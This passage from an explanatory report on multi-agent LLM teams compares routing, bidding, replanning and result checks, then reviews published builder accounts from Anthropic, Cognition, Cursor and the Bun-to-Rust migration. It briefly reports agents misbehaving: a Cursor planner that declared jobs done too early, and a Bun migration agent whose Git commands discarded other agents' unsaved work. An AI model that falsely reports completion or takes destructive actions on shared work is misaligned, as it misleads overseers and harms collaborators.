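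The complete failure on three faults is less striking given the experiment's design. The experimenters planted each fault in the text that the agent relied on, and every later stage needed the earlier result, so a wrong number would naturally spread through the chain. One agent also played all the stages, but in a real team another worker might have had separate information that exposed the error. The difference between visible and hidden faults probably generalizes better than the percentages. It appeared in both versions and in a repeat with three Claude models, although Opus 4.8 recovered from conflicting outputs in 10% of those runs.

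### Which remedy suits which mistake

The five kinds of misdirection need different remedies. The table shows what each remedy can correct in principle.

| Remedy | Can correct | Can't correct |
|---|---|---|
| A router that reads the whole request | Wrong worker, when keywords mislead | A job that belongs to no existing worker |
| Bidding for tasks | Wrong worker, when workers can judge their own ability | A part that the orchestrator never announces |
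| A trained router | Wrong worker and wrong split, on familiar kinds of task | Mistakes that its training didn't penalise |
| Workers that may ask or refuse | Wrong worker, unclear brief, wrong order | A brief that is clear but wrong |
| Replanning after evidence | Wrong split, wrong order, outdated brief | A mistake that leaves no evidence |
| Checks on returned work | Stopping too early, and any mistake visible in the result | A mistake that the check doesn't cover |

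### Finding the right worker

The cheapest improvement for a team that routes by keywords is to switch to a simple text matcher, which uses the text of the request and costs almost nothing to run. In the routing test by Chen and colleagues, the text matcher was right in 92% of the 26 cases, compared with 62% for the keyword router and 23% for a router that always made the same choice. The keyword router was right in both cases that the text matcher missed.

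The test is too easy to rank good routers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right every time, so it had no room to do better, and its lead over the text matcher is just two cases, which the experimenters wrote and labelled themselves. For a perfect score on n cases, the lower end of a standard 95% confidence interval (the Wilson interval) is

n / (n + 3.84),

which is 87% for 26 cases. A router with that accuracy would only just match a generalist in the previous section's example, where the break-even point was 0.873.

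Giving the orchestrator more time to think isn't a dependable alternative. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 completed 25.1% of steps correctly on its high reasoning setting and 30.2% on its low one, which used about 69% fewer tokens. Qwen3-Max improved from 30.2% to 41.3% with reasoning turned off. Zhu and colleagues think that a model's long reasoning crowds out its instructions and the workers' reports. They didn't test that explanation separately, and newer reasoning models may behave differently.

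Bidding gives the workers part of the decision. Reid Smith described the idea in *The Contract Net Protocol* (1980). A manager announces a task, the abilities it requires and a deadline for bids. Each qualified worker sends a bid saying what it can offer, and the manager awards the task to the best bidder. That worker may then split the task and announce the parts for bidding. In the library example, the server worker could bid for the database function by stating that it can open the database, while the page worker would not bid.

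Having workers bid for tasks helps when a worker knows more about its own abilities than the orchestrator does. If all n workers receive the announcement and bid, one assignment takes 2n + 1 messages instead of one. With the 110 agents in the office catalogue that Gillespie and Perry studied, that would be 221 messages. Stating the required abilities in the announcement reduces the number of bids, and an orchestrator that already knows the right worker can assign the task directly.

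Overconfident workers are a bigger problem than the extra messages. Suppose one of n workers is the right specialist and always bids. Each of the others wrongly makes an equally good bid with probability u, independently, and the orchestrator chooses at random among the best bids. The chance of choosing the specialist is

r = (1 − (1 − u)ⁿ) / (nu).

If u is 5%, r is 0.93 with four workers but only 0.80 with ten. With the success rates in the previous section's example, bidding would outperform a generalist only in teams of up to six workers. Copies of one model may also overestimate their ability on the same tasks, so their false bids wouldn't be independent. An orchestrator can guard against false bids by giving more weight to a worker's record on similar tasks than to the worker's description of its own ability.

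A trained router learns such records from experience. The router in Uno-Orchestra, the system by Cui and colleagues, is a small model with about 7 billion parameters that both splits a request and chooses a worker for each part. It first learned from the 61,201 example runs mentioned earlier. It then practised on 2,976 harder questions, with eight attempts at each, and received a reward for every attempt. If ĉ is the cost of an attempt on a scale from 0 to 1, the reward is

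- 1 − 0.1ĉ for a correct answer
- at most 0.1 for a wrong answer.

A correct answer therefore earns at least 0.9 however expensive it is, so the router can't gain by giving cheap wrong answers. During this practice, the workers appeared only as numbered labels that changed from one run to the next, so the router had to rely on their results rather than on a famous model's name.

Uno-Orchestra answered an average of 77.0% of questions correctly across 13 benchmarks. It did roughly 16% better than the best team with a hand-designed workflow, at about a tenth of the cost per question. Part of the saving comes from sending simple questions straight to one cheap worker. The scores measure only complete answers, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from choosing better workers and how much from splitting work less. The system can still misdirect work, as the website job described earlier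 shows.

### Asking questions and changing the plan

A worker that is allowed to ask questions can clarify an unclear brief before it does the wrong work. In MAST, failure to ask makes up 6.8% of labelled failures, though asking might not have saved those runs. The earlier rule for when a message is worth sending gives a rough estimate of the possible benefit. If fixing a wrong guess takes 8,000 tokens, a 400-token question and answer saves tokens on average whenever the chance of a wrong guess is above 5%. In the arithmetic test with ambiguous instructions, that chance was about 70%.

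Refusing is more useful when the brief is clear but the assignment is wrong. The page worker can say that it has no access to the database, and the test worker can say that the function doesn't exist yet. But a worker can't refuse a task that the orchestrator forgot to assign. It also has to notice the problem, and the hidden faults in OrchestraBench suggest that it often won't. None of these studies compares otherwise identical teams with and without the option to refuse, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

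Orchestrators have to replan in response to evidence and use that evidence well. Zhu and colleagues used an F1 score to measure how well orchestrators detected and recovered from workers' errors. GPT-5 scored 92.7%, yet it got only a quarter of its steps right and completed 11.7% of its tasks. Noticing an error is evidently easier than running the rest of the job. In the failed runs that Zhu and colleagues read, orchestrators sometimes spotted a problem and rearranged the tasks, but then often lost track of what the team had already done.

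Waiting for evidence can still help when parts of a job depend on each other. In *MULTILOOP*, Gottesman, Yona and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent revise the instructions and tools of a team that answers difficult search questions. They compared the team's work before and after the revisions on 11 questions where the result changed. Nine went from wrong to right, three of them because the orchestrator now ran dependent tasks in sequence instead of all at once. The other six improved mainly because the workers could download files and process them with code.

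### Checking the result, and when to stop

Checks can catch several kinds of misdirection because the checker doesn't need to know which mistake led to a bad result, but it does need something to compare the result with. Chen and colleagues tested this by giving the agent permission to correct anything that looked wrong. It recovered from 67% of faults when it also had a trusted value from the stage before the fault, and from 8% without that value, no better than an ordinary router. Each figure comes from only 24 runs, but the difference is far too large to be chance.

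For the library, the equivalent of a trusted value is a test member whose loans the developer already knows. An agent that opens the page as that member can see that the table should have three rows, which gives it much more evidence than an agent that only reads the workers' reports or judges the code by reading it. This test wouldn't reveal that the server also sends other people's loans, so that needs a second test with a changed member number.

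Cemri and colleagues tried two changes to ChatDev, whose agents write small programs. Clearer role instructions raised its success rate from 25.0% to 34.4%. The other change sent programs back for revision until a senior agent confirmed that the reviewers' objections had been met, up to a maximum number of rounds. This raised the success rate to 40.6%, still less than half. On a set of 32 programs, these rates correspond to 8, 11 and 13 successes, and a gain of five programs could be luck.

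In the experiment by Gottesman and colleagues, the revised team answered 71.9% of 890 test questions correctly, compared with 67.3% before the revision and 68.7% for the best single agent. Its workers took 250 steps per question instead of 152, so the gain may come partly from the extra computing. Of the 11 questions the researchers compared closely, the revised team got two wrong that the original team had answered correctly, and in both cases the orchestrator got stuck in long rounds of verification.

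The revision also did little to reduce misdirection. On the ten questions used to guide the revision, bad orchestration was among the most common problems at the start and was no less common in the best version. The coding agent had mostly rewritten instructions and added the download tool. It hadn't changed what workers report back to the orchestrator, and a fix for misdirected work may have to start with those reports.

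An invented example shows why repeated checks eventually stop being worth the time. Suppose a result is wrong 30% of the time, each check catches half the remaining errors, and the team repairs every error it catches. Suppose also that each check wrongly rejects 5% of good results, which wastes time but does no other harm.

| Check | Wrong before the check | Errors caught | Good results rejected |
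|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30% | 15% | 3.5% |
| Second | 15% | 7.5% | 4.3% |
| Third | 7.5% | 3.8% | 4.6% |

From the third check on, the team sends back for rework more good results than bad ones. If it also requires a check that finds no problems before it finishes, each false alarm starts another round. A fixed limit on rounds, like ChatDev's, prevents an endless loop, but an orchestrator that reaches the limit has to report the remaining doubts instead of claiming success.

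## Choosing an arrangement in practice

Several companies that sell agents have published accounts of the teams of agents they built, what went wrong and what they changed. The teams' jobs were far larger than most benchmark tasks, and some ran for weeks. But each company was describing its own product, often changed several things at once, and didn't compare its team with one agent given the same job and budget. This makes the accounts weak evidence of which arrangement is best, though they are good evidence of which problems come up.

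### Searching in parallel

In June 2025, two companies published apparently opposite advice within a day of each other. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes an orchestrator that plans a search, starts several workers at once and combines their findings. The workers can't coordinate with each other, and the orchestrator can't redirect them before the whole batch has finished. The design suits broad questions because they split into independent searches, and each worker has a full context window for its own part. The team correctly named the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, a task at which a single agent failed because it searched slowly, one step at a time.

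On Anthropic's internal evaluation, a team with Claude Opus 4 as orchestrator and Claude Sonnet 4 workers outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2%. However, a team typically uses roughly 3.75 times as many tokens as one agent (about 15 times as many as a chat, compared with about 4 times for an agent). Anthropic found that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, so much of the team's gain may come from searching more. On a related benchmark, with much smaller budgets, Kim and colleagues found almost no difference between an orchestrated team and one agent.

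Early versions of Anthropic's system misdirected a lot of work. The orchestrator started 50 workers for simple questions, and agents distracted each other with too many updates. When a brief said little more than "research the semiconductor shortage", one worker investigated the 2021 shortage of car chips, while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. Anthropic now has the orchestrator give each worker an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits. It also added rules that assign a simple fact one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls, while a comparison may get two to four workers with 10 to 15 calls each.

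### Writing in parallel

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, gave the opposite advice. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) imagines an orchestrator that has two workers build separate parts of a copy of Flappy Bird, a game in which the player steers a bird between green pipes. One worker builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., and the other builds a bird that moves wrongly. Giving both workers the original request and the earlier conversation prevents some misunderstandings, but the bird and the background may still have different visual styles because each worker chooses a style on its own as it draws.

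Yan argued that actions contain decisions that nobody has written down. The field name `due` is one such decision, and a brief written before the server function exists can't include it. He concluded that agents should see the full record of each other's work, and that the simplest way to do this is to have one agent do everything in sequence. For jobs too long for one context window, he suggested using a second model to compress the history into its key decisions. But a compressed history can omit the same details as a bad brief, and Yan acknowledged that compression is hard to get right.

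Yan revised this view ten months later. Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, reports that Cognition now uses teams in which one agent writes the code and others advise it. A reviewing agent finds an average of two bugs, about 58% of them severe, in each set of changes that Devin proposes. The reviewer works best when it starts without the writer's context, which is an exception to Yan's rule of sharing everything. He thinks that a short context makes the model more attentive, and that a reviewer that hasn't read the user's instructions is freer to question them. The writer then uses its fuller context to decide which objections to accept. Yan gives no figures for reviewers that did share the writer's context, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

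Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has gone much further with parallel writing. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes a first design in which agents of equal status claimed tasks in a shared file, locking it so that no two agents claimed the same task. Agents held locks too long or failed to release them, and twenty agents worked at the speed of two or three. Cursor then replaced the locks with a rule that an agent's edit fails if the file has changed since the agent last read it. This was more robust, but the agents still tended to make small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the hard parts.

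Cursor next divided the agents into planners and workers, which took several attempts. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin describes a version in which one agent planned, assigned tasks, reviewed code, merged changes and decided when the job was done. That agent began to pause at random, do the work itself and say the job was done too early. In the final design, planners write no code and can pass part of the job to subplanners. Workers don't communicate with each other. Each works on its own copy of the program and, when it finishes, sends its planner a note covering what it did, what it found and any concerns. Cursor also removed an agent that checked and merged all the changes, because hundreds of workers had to wait for it.

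This team wrote over a million lines of code for a web browser in about a week, though Cursor later acknowledged that the result fell far short of polished software. The failure of the first design is evidence against using peers who have no assigned parts and choose their own tasks. It is weaker evidence against using peers who each own a part and only need to agree on an interface, because the agents used the shared file mainly to claim tasks.

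In July 2026, Cursor published something closer to a controlled comparison. Lin reports in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that an old and a new version of the team each had to write SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. Both versions had the same models and the same amount of time. After four hours, the new version passed between 73% and 85% of a hidden test suite, depending on the models, and the old version passed between 11% and 77%. With the model Grok 4.5, the old team created three separate packages for the same database language and more than 70,000 merge conflicts before Cursor stopped it within two hours. The new team had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours.

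Both versions had planners and workers, so teams with the same basic arrangement can perform very differently. Cursor changed the version control, reviews, merging and design records all at once, so the experiment can't show which change mattered. It also doesn't show that a team was necessary, because Cursor reports no result for a single agent on the same job.

### Where the builders disagree

The two accounts from June 2025 conflict less than their titles suggest. Anthropic considered most programming a poor fit for its design because the parts depend too much on each other, and Yan was mainly concerned with agents that write. They differ on how much a brief can convey. Anthropic relies on a detailed brief when a part of the task is already separate, but Yan thinks even passing on the whole request isn't enough, because the important decisions are made later.

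Cursor's solution falls between these positions. Its planners make the design decisions before they delegate, and they must ensure that no two delegated tasks require deciding the same question. Conflicting decisions were the old team's biggest coordination failure, which supports Yan's diagnosis. But the solution also suggests that a planner can make many of the decisions early enough to put them in a brief.

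The companies also disagree about how easily programming can be divided into separate tasks. Yan objects that famous demonstrations, such as building a browser or a compiler, have a simple test of success, whereas most software also depends on people's taste. The SQLite agents can't have worked towards the hidden tests, because they didn't know the tests existed, but they had an 835-page manual that already answered most questions about what the program should do. Few companies have such a manual for a program they haven't written yet. *Cursor Agent Swarms*, a commentary on the experiment, adds that the experiment covers only one task and that the cheap worker model, Composer, is Cursor's own product.

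By 2026, the two companies' practices had become more similar. Cognition lets a managing agent split a large job among other agents and combine their results, much as Cursor's planners do. Yan calls unstructured groups of negotiating agents "mostly a distraction", and Cursor's workers never negotiate. The main remaining difference is that Cognition prefers one writer per task, while Cursor runs hundreds at once.

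They also share the unsolved problem of getting one worker's discovery to another worker who needs it. At Cognition, workers didn't pass on such discoveries by default, and Yan thinks this is because their models' training never required it.

Good briefs can also save money by making it practical to use cheaper workers. In the SQLite experiment, a new-version team with GPT-5.5 in every role cost $10,565, including $9,373 for the workers. A team with Opus 4.8 as planner and Composer 2.5 as worker cost $1,339, including $411 for the workers. Cheaper workers account for $8,962 of the $9,226 difference, and both teams eventually passed every test. On web searches, Kim and colleagues found a slight advantage for the opposite mix, a weak orchestrator with strong workers. The results may differ because a worker following a detailed design has less to decide than one searching the web.

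### Products in which agents can message each other

Some of the 2025 descriptions are out of date. Yan described Claude Code's subagents as never working in parallel with the main agent and usually just answering questions. Anthropic's guide *Run agents in parallel* now lists several ways to run many agents at once. According to the guide, the right choice depends on who directs the agents, whether they have to exchange findings, and whether their edits overlap.

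Claude Code's experimental team feature delivers messages automatically, so agents don't need to check for them. To reach everyone, an agent has to send each teammate a separate message. The shared task list also prevents some mistakes without any messages. If the test task depends on the server task, no agent can claim it until the server task is marked complete. But if the server agent finishes its task and doesn't mark it complete, the test agent keeps waiting even though the work is done.

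The feature doesn't give each agent its own copy of the program, so Anthropic advises dividing the files between agents. It suggests starting with three to five agents. For sequential tasks, edits to the same file, or work with many dependencies, it suggests using a single session or subagents instead. Anthropic therefore recommends fairly separable jobs even for a product designed around messages. When an agent submits a plan, the software approves it in the lead agent's session without the lead reviewing it, so the planning step doesn't serve as a check.

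### A procedure for choosing

A single agent is the sensible starting point, partly because every other arrangement needs a baseline for comparison. According to Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* (2026), some companies spent months building elaborate teams of agents, then got equivalent results from one agent with better instructions. Anthropic's own multi-agent teams typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as one agent on equivalent tasks.

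1. Run one agent on a few representative jobs. Keep it if it usually succeeds, or if each step needs the result of the step before. The 45% threshold proposed by Kim and colleagues is at most a rough guide to what counts as usually succeeding.
2. If one agent is too slow or runs out of context, divide the job into parts and list every choice on which the parts must agree. If the list is almost empty and the outputs are easy to check, use independent agents.
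3. If the list is longer but someone can settle every choice before the work starts, use an orchestrator and write those choices into the briefs. Use specialist workers only if the orchestrator picks the right one often enough to beat a generalist.
4. If important choices will emerge only during the work, let the affected agents message each other and see each other's current work.
5. If two parts require changes to the same piece of code, give both to one agent.

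These rules draw on separate experiments and builders' experience, and the fourth has the weakest support. Messages alone helped most pairs of coding agents only a little, so that rule also includes access to the work itself.

A team should divide work by what each agent needs to know, not by job title. In one of Anthropic's experiments, a team with a planner, a programmer, a tester and a reviewer used more tokens on coordination than on the work. The number of pieces isn't enough to justify delegating either. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* suggests delegating when a job has three or more independent pieces, but the library feature's three pieces aren't independent.

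A simple way for a developer to test a brief before relying on it is to give it to two agents and ask each to list the assumptions it would make. If one assumes that the date field is called `due` and the other assumes `due_date`, the brief should specify the field's name. Both agents should run on the model that will do the work, because two copies of one model may agree on an assumption that a different model would not make.

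### Three jobs

Suppose a group of librarians wants to find every published study of ways to get books returned on time. A good start is an orchestrator with about four workers, one each for fines, reminders, loan periods and everything else. If the librarians only need to screen a fixed list of 400 abstracts against written criteria, independent agents are enough.

The orchestrator should track how many studies turn up more than once, because frequent repeats mean that the workers' briefs overlap and need clearer limits. If most of the orchestrator's later briefs just pass one worker's discovery, such as a new search term, to another, the workers should write their findings in a store that all of them can read. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommends this when one agent's findings redirect another's research. It also warns that agents can keep responding to each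 other's entries without learning anything new, so the search needs a stopping rule, such as ending after several rounds without a new finding.

Some deliberate duplication can show how complete the search is. If two independent agents get the same brief and find 40 and 30 studies, with 24 in common, the estimated total is

40 × 30 / 24 = 50.

Together the two searches have found 46 studies, so about four are missing. This estimate assumes that the searches miss studies independently, but copies of one model will probably miss some of the same studies, so the number missing is likely to be higher.

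For the library's loans page, one agent is the best choice. In the earlier timing example, a single repair cancelled the time that a team saved. Anthropic's documentation for agent teams suggests separate agents for the server, page and tests of such a feature, but its *Building multi-agent systems* advises that the agent that writes a feature should also write its tests.

It can make sense to have the agent that built a feature run some tests and a separate agent run others. Testing the inside of the server function requires knowledge of the code, which the agent that wrote it already has. Checking that a member with three loans sees three rows requires knowing only what was requested. One agent can therefore build the feature and write the detailed tests, while a second agent with a clean context opens the finished page and checks what it shows.

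The developer should switch to a team of two workers with a written interface if the feature grows to include reservations and fines, and the agent starts contradicting its earlier choices or filling its context. If the server worker then has to change that interface after the page worker has started, the two need to communicate directly.

One of the best-documented large code migrations used very little communication. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines in 1,448 files. Sumner works at Anthropic and used a Claude model that the company hadn't yet released.

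He first spent about three hours with Claude on a guide that matched patterns in the old code to patterns in the new language. Agents then translated three files as a trial. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two looked for faults and a fourth corrected them. An ordinary script, not an agent, selected the next task.

The full run went wrong after about two minutes. The agents shared one working folder, and one of them ran a Git command that sets aside all unsaved changes, including those of other agents. Another agent restored changes that had been set aside, and a command to discard everything followed. The three-file trial hadn't revealed this dependency on a shared resource, so a trial should include enough agents working at the same time to get in each other's way. Sumner solved the problem without messages between agents. He banned those commands and divided the work among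 four copies of the program, with 16 agents on each.

None of the translated code worked at first. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the translation took about two days and that fixing some 1,600 compiler errors took roughly another 12 hours. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* reports that the migration took eleven days from first commit to merge, with 99.8% of the existing tests passing. The workers had little to ask each other because the old program defined the interfaces and the guide settled most of the new choices.

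A migration without a large test suite deserves more caution. By January 2026, Cursor's agents had spent over three weeks moving the company's own code from one web framework to another. The result passed early automated checks but still needed careful review.

In a migration like Bun's, the same error in many files is the most useful warning sign. It means the guide lacks a rule, so the developer should stop, correct the guide and rerun the affected files. If workers keep changing a module that many others use, the team should give that module one owner and notify the agents that depend on it of every change.

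### Messages only when an interface changes

In many teams, workers need to send messages at some times and stay silent at others. One option is a form of Garicano and Prat's management by exception, in which workers send a message only when they change something that another part of the task relies on.

Suppose ten workers each complete 12 steps, and six interface changes occur, each affecting three other workers. A message uses 200 tokens per recipient, and a worker that misses a change needs 8,000 tokens for repairs. These invented figures illustrate how token use compares if regular updates prevent every mismatch.

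| When workers send messages | Tokens for messages | Tokens for repairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| To everyone after every step | 216,000 | 0 | 216,000 |
| To affected workers after a change | 3,600 | 0 | 3,600 |
| The same, but 20% of messages are missing | 2,880 | 28,800 | 31,680 |
| Never | 0 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

In this example, constant updates use more tokens than silence. Even if workers forget to send a fifth of the necessary messages, constant updates save tokens overall only when repairing a missed change takes more than about 59,000 tokens. A repair could take that many if nobody notices the mismatch until members are using the page.

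The weak point of relying on messages is that the sender has to realise its change affects another agent. Software tools can sometimes detect this more reliably. Cursor lets an agent change central code even if this breaks other parts, as long as the agent leaves a comment explaining why. The compiler then reports an error in every part that still depends on the old version, and the agent working on that part finds the comment and updates the code. Cursor also links code to the design document behind it, and the compiler checks those links.

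This takes up some working time, because the program doesn't build until the agents have made their repairs. It also works only for dependencies the compiler can detect. The library's page reads `due_date` from data that arrives while the program runs, so the compiler may not detect a mismatch. The developer could instead write a small test that compares the server's reply with the agreed list of fields. Claude Code can run this test when an agent tries to mark its task complete. If the test fails, it can block the completion and tell the agent why. The server agent then has to restore the agreed name, or change the agreement and tell the page agent.

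Other mixtures add a shared text or another agent. Cursor's agents maintain a guide to whatever surprised them, and the software loads the guide's index into every new agent's context. Cursor limits the index's length, which is sensible because 300 agents loading a 2,000-token index would use 600,000 tokens before starting work. When two workers' changes conflict, a neutral agent merges them, because the workers tended to overwrite the other's change or abandon their own.

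Each addition should solve a problem the team has already had. The hybrid teams tested by Kim and colleagues took about six times as many turns as a single agent and succeeded no more often. A few links that carry only interface changes should add much less overhead, but Cursor doesn't measure the overhead of each of its mechanisms separately.
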